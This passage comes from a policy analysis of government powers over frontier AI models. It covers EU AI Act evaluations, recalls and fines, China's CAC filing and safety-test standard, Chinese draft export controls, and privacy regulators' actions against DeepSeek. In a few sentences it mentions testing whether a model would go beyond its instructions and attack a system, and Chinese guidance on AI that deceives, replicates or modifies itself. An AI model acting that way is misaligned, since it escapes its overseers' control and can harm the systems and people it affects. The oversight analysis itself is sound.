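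The EU's AI Office has the power to evaluate models, which UK AISI does not. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Office must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states. It can then test a model itself or appoint independent experts. The Commission set out the detailed rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

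The Commission may ask for access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. It can demand as much access as the company's own employees have, and can require the company to switch off logs that would record the testers' activity. The power over logs addresses a weakness of voluntary testing, in which a developer may be able to watch an evaluation and learn how the testers work.

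When choosing experts, the Commission must consider whether they have had contracts with the provider, or any other provider, in at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts do not automatically exclude anyone. The rule protects the independence of the tests, but it could count against some of the most experienced people, many of whom have worked for developers.

The AI Act's strongest measures are in Article 93, which lets the European Commission request that a provider mitigate a risk, restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. In EU product law, a withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also applies to products people already have. For a hosted model, a recall would presumably mean ending existing customers' access.

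The Commission can only "request" that a provider withdraw a model, but a provider that ignores the request can be fined. The provider has to carry out the withdrawal, and the Act gives the Commission no technical means of doing so itself.

Article 93 sets uneven conditions on the Commission's powers. The Commission can ask for mitigation only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. The clause on withdrawal and recall has no such condition, so on its wording the Commission could take the more drastic step on less evidence. A court would probably expect a comparable justification, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate. Another clause lets the Commission request compliance with Articles 53 and 54 but omits Article 55, which contains the safety duties. If a provider had not tested its model, the Commission could not use that clause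 to order the missing tests. It would have to evaluate the model, restrict it or fine the company.

A company normally has at least ten working days to be heard before the Commission adopts a measure, a safeguard that Article 94 applies from general EU product law. The company can also offer to reduce the risk itself, and the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. These commitments would be in a formal decision that a court could interpret, unlike the promises Anthropic made to the US Commerce Department in June.

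### Emergency measures and their weak point

The steps above could take months. For urgent cases, Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine. The Commission can prevent a model "from being made available on the market" if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act.

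This is the closest EU equivalent to the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act. For example, a company might announce that it will launch a systemic-risk model in Europe next week, having never notified the Commission about it. The missing notification could be the apparent breach, and the Commission could block the launch if the danger were serious enough. Unlike the American bill, the regulation sets no maximum duration for the order.

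A developer would have a good argument against such an order. The AI Act's articles on model providers do not mention interim measures. The Commission created them in an implementing regulation, and the two articles it cited as authority let it make "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and fines. EU courts do not let implementing rules add essential elements to a law. The developer could argue that a power to keep a product off the market is plainly an essential element, and that EU competition law and the Digital Services Act both provide for interim measures in the main legislation.

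The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that the new rule only sets out how to do so quickly. Article 94 supports this argument because it borrows from product law that lets officials skip the hearing in an emergency. But it is also unclear whether the Commission could fine a provider for defying an interim order, because Article 101 does not expressly include this among its four grounds for a fine. The Commission would have to treat the order as a measure under Article 93 or base the fine on the original breach. Interim orders, which are the Commission's fastest power, will have the least certain legal basis of its powers until a court decides these questions.

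### Calculating a fine and appealing it

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €400 million | €12 million | €15 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |

The 3% and €15 million limits on fines are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, a company can owe more than 3% of its turnover, and a laboratory with almost no revenue could be fined up to €15 million. When setting a fine, the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and must keep the fine proportionate.

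The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer a request for information or answering it misleadingly, refusing to take a measure under Article 93, or denying access for an evaluation. It must first send the company its preliminary findings. The company then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes, and can ask to see the file. Outside lawyers and experts may see confidential documents that the company itself cannot.

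The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine. Each request for information or other investigative step restarts that period, but the total cannot normally exceed ten years. A company that withdraws its model after a breach can still be fined, although an early withdrawal would probably reduce the fine.

An appeal goes first to the EU's General Court and can then go to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. They can also annul a request for a recall if it has binding effects, as it probably does when refusal can lead to a fine. Suing does not automatically suspend the Commission's decision, so a company that wants to keep its model on sale in the meantime has to persuade a judge that the case is urgent. Even so, the company would get reasons for the decision and a full judicial review, neither of which US export-control law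 assured Anthropic.

### Enforcement since 2 August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of receiving its powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler's firm is the EU representative of several model providers, so he was well placed to know when the requests arrived.

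According to Mondaq, there were two sets. One concerned model security, independent evaluations, and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Arab 48 instead links the figure of more than 30 to safety and security measures, and adds that Chinese companies were among the recipients. The Commission has not published the names, but Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed that the recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models.

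The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a company about its duties. A company need not answer a simple request about an AI system that the AI Office supervises. But under Article 91, a model provider "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 allows a fine if it does not. Mätzler reports that providers of systemic-risk models also received questions about their Article 55 duties.

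On 11 September, a journalist asked the Commission about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents. A month later, Arab 48 reported that officials were reviewing the companies' replies, and pointed out that a request does not mean a company has broken the law.

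The threat of a recall may influence a company before the Commission orders one. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until the company proves compliance could hurt more than a fine. That is plausible for a developer with many European business customers, who might switch to a competitor during the interruption.

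Outsiders can also bring evidence to the AI Office. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain that the model's provider has broken Articles 53 to 55, and employees and contractors can report problems anonymously. The general complaints tool excludes the duties in those articles, so a member of the public who suspects that a frontier model is unsafe cannot use it to report that. An anonymous employee may be the AI Office's best source on what a developer in California or Hangzhou does before a release.

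For models put on the market before 2 August 2025, the Commission cannot enforce these rules until August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

### Internal use and models kept out of Europe

The Act is much weaker against a model that a company uses only in-house. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The preamble also exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. That exemption does not cover systemic-risk models, so lawmakers were evidently worried about internal use of powerful models.

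But a preamble helps judges interpret a law and does not create duties by itself. The Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use "in the Union", so it might cover a Paris developer that used an unreleased systemic-risk model in its daily work, but probably not an American developer that used one only in San Francisco. Virkkunen has said that the rules cover the life cycle of a model, and Article 55 mentions risks from development. The AI Office can therefore ask how a company handled a model before it went on sale in Europe, but only once it is on sale, when any harm from internal use may already have happened. The regular summaries that California requires address internal use more directly.

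A company can also keep a model out of Europe. The duties apply to each model separately, so a developer could sell one model in Berlin and offer a more capable one only in the United States, without having to give the AI Office a risk report on the second. It therefore matters legally which versions are available in the EU, but the Commission declined to say which were when it threatened a recall in September, according to Cornelißen, who cites the news site Heise.

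A model that is kept out of the EU can still be used to harm people there. In the earlier example of the hospital in country D, the attacker used a hosted model from another country. If D is Spain and the provider has never offered the model in the EU, the AI Office has no power over it under these rules. Even if the provider had offered it in Spain, a recall from the EU market would leave an attacker outside the EU with full access. A recall therefore protects Europeans who use the model far better than those attacked with it. A provider might switch the model off worldwide to avoid managing two versions, but the Act does not clearly require this.

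### Open weights and companies with no European assets

Providers that release a systemic-risk model under an open licence still have the systemic-risk duties. Arab 48 explains that open-source providers can avoid some documentation duties, but not for systemic-risk models. Providers of those models also need a representative.

Suppose a company outside the EU publishes such a model, appoints no representative, ignores every letter from the Commission and has no assets in the EU. The Commission can find a breach and fine the company €15 million or more, but national courts in the EU would have no assets from which to collect the fine, and foreign courts generally do not collect another government's fines. A recall also would not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

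The Commission would still have some influence through companies inside Europe. Under its 2025 guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU from its distribution and a European company builds the model into a product anyway, that company can count as the model's provider. The Commission can then fine the company, but may not get a good risk assessment from it, because the company did not train the model and may know little about how the developer trained it.

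The EU has more leverage over a large foreign company with European customers, because the company has revenue to lose, probably has assets to seize, and will want to release its next model in the EU too. The late-August requests to Chinese companies may show whether the same pressure works on developers with less business in Europe.

### Mythos and the limits of a right to access

A right to examine models is useful only if the authority holding it can carry out the examination. When the Commission set up the AI Office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, but their work also includes research funding and innovation policy. For model testing, the office now has a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, and can call on outside experts, including members of its scientific panel. This help is useful, but part-time advisers cannot replace a permanent team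 that tests each new model, as UK AISI's does.

A more basic problem is that the AI Office can demand access to a model only if the provider has placed it on the EU market. Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview with only a small group of partners, and UK AISI tested it without any legal power to demand access. Giving one European company access could be enough to place the model on the EU market, since the definition does not require a public launch. If all the partners were outside the EU, European officials could only ask for access, and Anthropic could lawfully refuse.

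The Commission would have had a better claim to authority over Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5. If Anthropic offered Fable 5 to European customers, the AI Office could argue that the model was already on the EU market and that the two names described different safeguards. The implementing regulation would then support a request to test the model without Fable's filters. Anthropic could reply that Mythos 5 was a separate product that it had never offered in Europe.

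While it was in force, the US export-control order of 12 June would have blocked even a valid request. The order covered the AI Office's staff in Brussels, so Anthropic could not have complied with both the order and the request without an American licence. Anthropic would have had a strong defence against an EU fine, since obeying a compulsory order at home is hardly negligent, but the Commission still would not have had access to the model. After the order ended, access for foreign partners was still under negotiation.

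Article 92 lets the Commission demand access to a model only to check the provider's compliance or investigate a systemic risk, and the access must suit that purpose. Even if the Commission gained access to Mythos this way, it could not pass the model to a European hospital to test the hospital's own defences. Yet much of Mythos's value lies in finding weaknesses in banks, hospitals and power networks before attackers do. To use the model for this, Europe would need Anthropic's agreement and, if new export controls applied, the US government's as well.

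## China's security assessment and filing before public release

Unlike the EU's AI Act, Chinese rules require some AI services to pass an official check before the public can use them. Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public in mainland China has normally had to assess it, send the results to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and wait for a filing number. The check mostly covers the content a model generates, with very little attention to its capabilities.

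### Which services have to file

The CAC and six other government bodies issued the main rules in July 2023. These rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023, English text from AGORA), apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. They cover services offered through an API as well as chatbots.

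Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing only for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The phrase comes from 2018 rules on forums, livestreams, chat groups and other services through which people can express opinions publicly or organise. In practice, a general chatbot is covered, but a tool that only designs machine parts might not be. The requirement does not depend on computing power, so it applies to a small model in a popular app but not to a far more powerful model that only its developer uses.

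In practice, China is stricter than the legal text. Article 17 does not explicitly require providers to file before launch, although an April 2023 draft had required an assessment first. The 2022 rules on algorithm filing, which Article 17 refers to, give providers ten working days after launch to file. The CAC nonetheless treats a completed filing as a condition for opening a generative AI service to the public, so the filing works much like a licence.

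### From the provincial office to a filing number

A provider usually needs two filings. For the algorithm filing, it submits details of the service, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment through an online system. The CAC then has 30 working days to accept a complete application or explain why it will not.

The second filing, for the generative AI service itself, is the more demanding one:

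1. The provider applies to the CAC's provincial office with a safety assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
2. Provincial officials check the documents and try out the service.
3. If they are satisfied, they send the application to the national CAC, which reviews it again.
4. The national CAC issues a filing number, and the service can open.

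The 2023 measures set no deadline for this second filing. A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model can usually register with the provincial office alone.

Baidu first showed its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the general public on 31 August, about two weeks after the measures took effect. Baidu spent part of that time waiting for the rules to take effect, so the gap is a poor guide to how long a review takes now. The CAC counted 302 filed services at the end of 2024 and 346 three months later, and the total has grown since. It does not publish a list of refusals. One delay became public in June 2025, when the Financial Times reported that the CAC had not yet approved AI features that Apple had developed with Alibaba.

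### What the 2025 standard tests

The current test procedure is in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" means the standard is recommended, not compulsory. But its stated purpose includes supporting the filing process, so a company that ignored it would need another way to satisfy the CAC. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped to draft it, along with universities and government institutes. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

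Before collecting training data from a source, such as a website, the provider has to sample it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider may not use that source. The provider then tests the assembled data and the model.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Required result | Failures allowed in that sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable | 160 |
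| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable | 2% of the sample |
| Answers to risky questions, by hand and again by software | 1,000 questions each time | At least 90% acceptable | 100 each time |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused | 15 answers |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused | 15 refusals |

The risky questions come from a bank of at least 2,000, which the provider must update monthly and which must cover 31 types of risk. Each of the 17 types that concern discrimination and political or otherwise prohibited content needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14 needs at least 20. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the provider has a lot of freedom in choosing the other 870.

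If a provider draws 1,000 questions at random from a bank of 2,000, the model can give up to 100 unacceptable answers and still pass. It does not have to reach 90% on each type of risk. A type with 50 questions in the bank would supply about 25 of the 1,000. A model could therefore fail every question on three such types, about 75 in all, and still pass if it made no more than 25 mistakes on the rest.

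The public service may give fewer bad answers than this suggests, because the test scores the model's raw answers and a provider can add filters that catch some of the bad ones before users see them.

A company also cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse every political question. The model fails if it refuses more than 15 of 300 questions that it should answer, which include ones about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". The assessor must also find its answers acceptable.

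The provider can do much of this testing itself. The standard's predecessor, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), translated by CSET, let a provider carry out the assessment or hire an outside agency. At least three people in positions of responsibility had to sign an in-house report. The provider could submit a report with some failures if it explained them, so the regulator still had to decide whether the service was good enough. The 2025 standard sets out the tests in more detail but does not repeat the rules on who signs.

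For a frontier developer, the rule on updates may matter more than the first test. The standard requires a new in-house assessment after an important upgrade, and the filing rules require the company to update its filing when details change. But the standard does not require the company to wait for officials to test the new model. A much more capable model could therefore arrive as an upgrade to a chatbot that the CAC approved years earlier, and how closely officials would examine it depends more on their practice than on the written rules.

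### Hacking, weapons and loss of control

Of the 31 types of risk, eight concern prohibited content such as subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations, and seven concern the rights of other people. The last two concern the accuracy and usefulness of answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. Hacking, biological weapons and loss of control are not on the list.

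A tester could still count instructions for making a pathogen under a broader heading, such as content that endangers national security or promotes terrorism, but the standard does not require any questions about pathogens. The scoring would also be unsuitable for such questions. Allowing some failures makes some sense for insulting remarks, but one good answer about a weapon may be enough to cause a disaster. If the bank of 2,000 questions included 20 about pathogens, about ten would appear in the sample, and a model that answered all ten in full would use up a tenth of its permitted failures.

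The standard does require providers to protect their models from attackers. They must look for hidden backdoors in their models, fix flaws in the software they use and watch for malicious inputs. These measures do not assess whether the model could help someone break into a hospital's computers, or whether it would go beyond its instructions and attack a system, which UK AISI tested in GPT-6 Astra.

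The 2024 document came closer to covering these dangers. It advised providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, replicate itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to malware and biological and chemical weapons. It set no test or pass rate for any of this, and the 2025 standard omits the advice. The committee behind both documents discussed weapons and loss of control in a broader, non-binding safety framework in September 2025.

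Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, added an article on AI that calls for better risk monitoring, assessment and supervision, and raised the maximum fines for breaches of the law. The new article does not itself create tests for dangerous capabilities, but a ministry could cite it when writing them.

### Suspending a Chinese service and blocking a foreign one

Officials can ask a provider to explain its training data, model and algorithms, and Article 19 of the 2023 measures requires it to cooperate. If a provider breaks the measures, Article 21 tells officials to apply the penalties in other laws first. Where those laws set no penalty, officials can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or give it a deadline to correct the problem. If the company refuses to correct it, or if the case is serious, they order it to suspend the service.

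The measures set no limit on how long a suspension can last and provide no hearing of their own. A company can ask for administrative reconsideration or sue under China's general administrative law, but it normally has to obey in the meantime. Before launch, officials can more easily withhold the filing number, which leaves the company with no suspension order to challenge.

Under Article 20, if a service from outside mainland China does not comply with Chinese rules, the CAC can tell other authorities to take "technical measures and other necessary measures", which in practice means blocking it. This works even if the foreign company has no office or money in China, because the CAC relies on Chinese network operators. The CAC therefore avoids much of the enforcement problem that the European Commission has with a provider that ignores its letters.

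Like a recall from the EU market, though, blocking does not stop an attacker abroad from using the service against people in China.

### Research, internal use and open weights

The 2023 measures do not apply to companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023) notes that this exempts research and internal use. A developer could therefore use an unreleased model to write its own code and search for software flaws for a year without filing anything under these rules.

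The measures also don't cover a service that a Chinese company offers only to people abroad. So the CAC could delay a chatbot's release in Beijing while the company sold the same model to customers in Brazil.

Open weights are harder to classify because the measures regulate services, and a downloadable file is not obviously a service. A laboratory that publishes weights worldwide but runs no chatbot in China has a good argument that it need not file. The CAC could reply that people in China can download the file, and that the measures cover services provided through "other means". Either way, anyone who builds a public service in China on those weights has to comply. The 2024 document also instructed such companies to use only filed foundation models, which gave laboratories a commercial reason to file. The 2025 standard drops that instruction.

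The standard's safeguards are easy to avoid once people have the model's weights. The standard requires services that run on a user's own device to check answers against a keyword list and keep safety logs, but a person who runs a downloaded model without a commercial service can leave out both.

### The draft controls on sending models abroad

In July 2026 The Straits Times carried a report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai to discuss export limits (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*). Concern about American models such as Mythos had made the issue more pressing.

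On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Six would be prohibited and 17 would need a licence, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026). Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes the entries. The prohibited group includes AI that generates malicious code and can attack critical infrastructure, above certain performance thresholds. The licensed group includes AI that helps to find software vulnerabilities, and the weights, source code and architecture of large models that meet any one of three conditions:

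- training took at least 10^26 computing operations
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters (individual weights)
- it ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities.

*MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), an analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk, found no released Chinese model estimated to have reached the computing threshold. The highest estimate was about 2 × 10^25 operations. Four models, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max, reached the second threshold of 2 trillion parameters. A developer could avoid that threshold by building a slightly smaller model, but the top-ten test is harder to avoid because the draft names no ranking body and accepts several kinds of ranking.

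A restricted model would not need a licence for every use abroad, according to commerce ministry answers reproduced in *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

| How a restricted model reaches people abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app or website | Not a technology export |
| Light version on a user's own device | Not a technology export |
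| Installation on servers abroad | Licence needed |
| Installation on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Licence needed, but approval can be automatic |
| Publication of new open weights | Approval can be automatic |
| Weights already public | Exempt |

The Chinese draft controls transfer of the technology but not remote access, which is nearly the opposite of the US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A hacker abroad could still use a restricted model through its API, so the draft would protect Chinese know-how much better than it would protect foreigners from misuse.

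The commerce ministry also gives safety as a reason. *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, in the state newspaper Global Times, reports the ministry's concern that non-state actors could acquire AI that writes malicious code. This is a fair reason to ban the export of specialised attack tools, but it fits less well with automatic approval for open weights, since a powerful general model may also be able to write malicious code.

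One part of the announcement has been binding since 16 October. Companies must register before they sell the listed technologies abroad, license them for foreign use or transfer control of them to a foreign owner. The rule also covers exports that were already under way on that date. According to IT之家, a social media account run by the state broadcaster reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then gone ahead with open-source releases and overseas licensing. If that report is right, registration delayed them by six days at most.

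ChinaTalk connects the rule on foreign owners with Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, and Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. Under the draft, officials could treat a similar sale as an export that needs a licence, even if the company had moved abroad first.

Public comments on the draft closed on 15 November. Akin still described the new list as a proposal on 20 November.

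### Published tests and secret decisions

The best argument for the Chinese system is that hundreds of services have been through it. Officials can stop a launch without proving in court that a model is dangerous. Developers can read the test, including its sample sizes and pass rates, whereas the US framework is unpublished. Chinese officials could also add tests for hacking or biological misuse to the existing procedure.

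The system has not prevented rapid progress either. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Chinese start-ups made significant progress in closing the gap with American leaders in the summer of 2026, although it lists content controls and licensing among the industry's difficulties.

The decisions are much less open than the test. The CAC lists the services it has accepted, but does not publish the applications it has turned down, its reasons or the test results. An outsider cannot tell whether a model is being held up for giving dangerous medical advice or for giving an honest account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Other companies cannot learn from a refusal either, so to be safe they will probably censor more than the rules require.

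Political control is an explicit purpose of the rules. Article 4 requires services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", and content that violates them is the first category of risk in the standard. The provider's list of blocked keywords must contain at least 10,000 entries, with at least 200 for each of the eight risks in that category. Another country could adopt the sequence of testing, review and approval without these rules, but it would still need to guard against officials using their approval power to control what a model may output. In the United States, such control would also raise the First Amendment problem of prior restraint.

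The system may be less strict in practice than its text suggests. CSET's translators question how far regulators can enforce the tougher parts of the 2025 standard, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

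## Italy's order against DeepSeek

On 30 January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered the two Chinese companies that ran DeepSeek's chatbot to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. DeepSeek is a start-up in Hangzhou whose R1 model had become famous that month. The Garante acted under privacy law, so the order did not depend on how dangerous the model was. Unlike China's internet regulator, the Garante could not require a chatbot to pass a check before release. The order also had no effect on copies of R1's weights, which DeepSeek had already published.

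### From questions to an order in two days

Altroconsumo, an Italian consumer organisation, had complained to the Garante after examining DeepSeek's terms, according to Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*. According to the Garante's press release, *IA* (2025), it asked the companies on 28 January which personal data they collected, from what sources, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether they stored it on servers in China. It also asked what information they used to train the model and, if they scraped personal data from the web, how they informed the people concerned. The companies had 20 days to answer.

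The companies replied the next day. According to the order, the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), they said they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, and that they had removed the app from Italian app stores. They also claimed that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) did not apply to them.

When the Garante checked on 30 January, the app was no longer in Apple's and Google's stores. But the website still worked, and anyone with an account could log in, although DeepSeek was limiting new registrations because of what it called large-scale attacks. In a press release that day, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Garante called the reply completely insufficient and announced the order and an investigation.

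The Garante had imposed a similar ban on ChatGPT in March 2023. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) recounts that OpenAI improved its privacy notices, let users opt out of having their data used for training, and got the ban lifted within weeks. The Garante still fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and the company appealed.

### The legal route through the GDPR

Article 3(2)(a) of the GDPR covers a company outside the EU if it offers goods or services, even free ones, to people in the EU. The Garante found that DeepSeek "unquestionably" did so, but gave brief reasons. DeepSeek could have argued that it did not intend to serve people in the EU. Under the GDPR's preamble, the fact that people there can open a website is not enough to show that intent, and regulators should look for other signs, such as the languages the company uses. DeepSeek's privacy policy was only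 in English. But the company had only just removed its app from the Italian app stores, and it was still serving Italians who had signed up.

Article 27 requires such a company to appoint a representative in the EU. DeepSeek had none until 28 May 2025, when it named Prighter, a firm in Vienna. The Greek authority had ordered it to appoint a representative a week earlier. Christakis and Raj conclude that regulators may get faster results by enforcing narrow, clear duties. That seems right, but this duty was also easy to meet. Like a representative under the AI Act, Prighter gives officials a contact but no assets they could seize.

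Article 58(2)(f) lets an authority limit or ban data processing. The Garante used this power urgently, before finishing its investigation. It called the limitation "definitive", which here means the order has no end date. The order took effect when the companies received it. They had 60 days to appeal to an Italian court. Defying the order could lead to fines and a criminal penalty.

The Garante could act alone because DeepSeek had no establishment in the EU. Otherwise, the authority in the country of its main EU establishment would normally have led the case. Because there was no lead authority, DeepSeek soon faced inquiries, complaints or public warnings in about a dozen other EU countries. On 12 February the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, widened its ChatGPT task force to cover AI enforcement generally.

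### Findings about data and not about danger

The Garante found that DeepSeek had failed to answer its main questions, and that the privacy policy was incomplete and vague about the legal basis for each use of data. It also objected that storing data in China breached the GDPR's security rules and that DeepSeek had no EU representative. None of these findings concerned R1's capabilities, so a far more dangerous model could have avoided the order if its developer had adequate privacy documents and stored its data in Europe.

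Data law can sometimes affect the model itself. In a case involving the payment service Kakao Pay, South Korea's privacy regulator ordered the destruction of AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. The Garante's questions about training data could in principle lead to a similar finding. But that finding would still be about where the data came from, and the order would bind the developer, not everyone who had a copy of the model.

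The US testing centre CAISI examined DeepSeek's models later in 2025. Christakis and Raj report that CAISI described security flaws and a tendency to repeat Chinese government narratives as risks to developers, consumers and US national security. CAISI could not restrict the models, and the Garante, which had power over the service, had not assessed those risks.

### What people in Italy could still use

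The order was addressed only to the two DeepSeek companies, and it covered only the personal data they processed through their own service.

| Route to the model | Position on 30 January 2025 | Who could close it |
|---|---|---|
| App from Apple or Google | Already gone from the Italian stores | DeepSeek or the store operators |
| Website and existing accounts | Still working; the order barred DeepSeek from processing these users' data | DeepSeek, or Italian internet providers if an authority could order them to block it |
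| The same model on another company's servers | Outside the order | The company that hosts it |
| Downloaded weights | Outside the order | The person or business running them |

Microsoft added R1 to its Azure cloud service on 29 January, the day before the order. An Italian business that used the model through Azure sent its prompts to Microsoft, not DeepSeek. The Garante could have investigated Microsoft's handling of that data but could not assume that Microsoft had committed the same breaches.

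Someone who runs the weights on their own computer does not have to send anything to China, and the GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household use. But a company that uses the weights to process customers' data has duties under the GDPR. The Garante could order that company to stop the processing, but would first have to find out about it.

Running the model locally helps privacy because it removes the Garante's complaint about Chinese servers, but it weakens safety because no provider can then watch for misuse or cut off a user.

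The Italian ban was still in force in January 2026, according to Christakis and Raj. DeepSeek had revised its privacy policy in February 2025, adding a section for European users, and again in December. The December version still gave Europeans no clear way to keep their prompts out of training.

Downloads of DeepSeek's models from the Hugging Face website rose by 960% in the nine months after R1's release. Christakis and Raj see no discernible effect of regulation on the company's global growth. That conclusion is fair, but the worldwide total doesn't show what happened in Italy, and European regulation probably didn't affect most of those downloads. They also cite Microsoft's estimates that DeepSeek had 89% of the market in China, 56% in Belarus and 43% in Russia but remained little used in North America and Europe.

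They attribute DeepSeek's low share in the West partly to regulation. Another explanation is that ChatGPT was already popular there, while American chatbots are unavailable in several of the countries where DeepSeek is most popular.

### South Korea's negotiated suspension

DeepSeek entered the South Korean market on 15 January 2025, and the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) sent it questions on 31 January. The company admitted that it had not properly considered Korean law. The PIPC recommended a suspension while the company made improvements, and DeepSeek accepted, according to Fortune (2025).

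The suspension began on 15 February and stopped only new downloads of the app. People who already had the app or used the website could still use DeepSeek, as Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th* explains. A PIPC official later stressed that DeepSeek had suspended downloads voluntarily, not because of an order.

The PIPC published its findings on 24 April. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data* reports that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to Volcano, a cloud platform owned by ByteDance, and that the PIPC considered this transfer unnecessary. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) adds that DeepSeek claimed not to collect data from children under 14 but had not checked ages at registration. DeepSeek had already stopped sending new prompts to Volcano, on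 10 March according to Asia Business Daily or 10 April according to Christakis and Raj. It had also written a Korean privacy policy, begun checking users' ages and let users opt out of having their prompts used for training.

The PIPC recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had already sent to Volcano, establish a legal basis for sending data abroad and appoint a Korean representative. Under Korean law, a company that accepts the PIPC's corrective recommendations within ten days is treated as having received a binding order. DeepSeek then had 60 days to report what it had done.

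DeepSeek restored downloads on 28 April, 72 days after suspending them. *DeepSeek resumes services in South Korea after privacy compliance* (Lee, 2025) reports that the company formally accepted the recommendations, but Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* describes the acceptance as partial. Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker, *Republic of Korea*, marks the case as concluded on 27 November 2025.

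The PIPC got more changes out of DeepSeek than the Garante did, while restricting less of the service. Christakis and Raj suggest that DeepSeek took the PIPC's threats more seriously after the Kakao Pay case, and may have valued the Korean market more than any single European one. DeepSeek has not explained its reasons, and a company with fewer than 200 staff may have been unable to answer a dozen authorities at once. The Garante also had little to bargain with, since DeepSeek had said it did not want to be in Italy.

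### Berlin's notice to Apple and Google

On 6 May 2025, Berlin's data-protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to remove its apps from the German app stores, stop sending Germans' data to China, or meet the GDPR's conditions for sending it. DeepSeek did none of these, and on 27 June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025).

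Kamp used Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The article lets anyone report illegal content to a platform, which must review the report promptly and decide what to do. Such a report is not an order. It can remove the platform's protection from liability, but only if the illegality is clear without a detailed legal examination.

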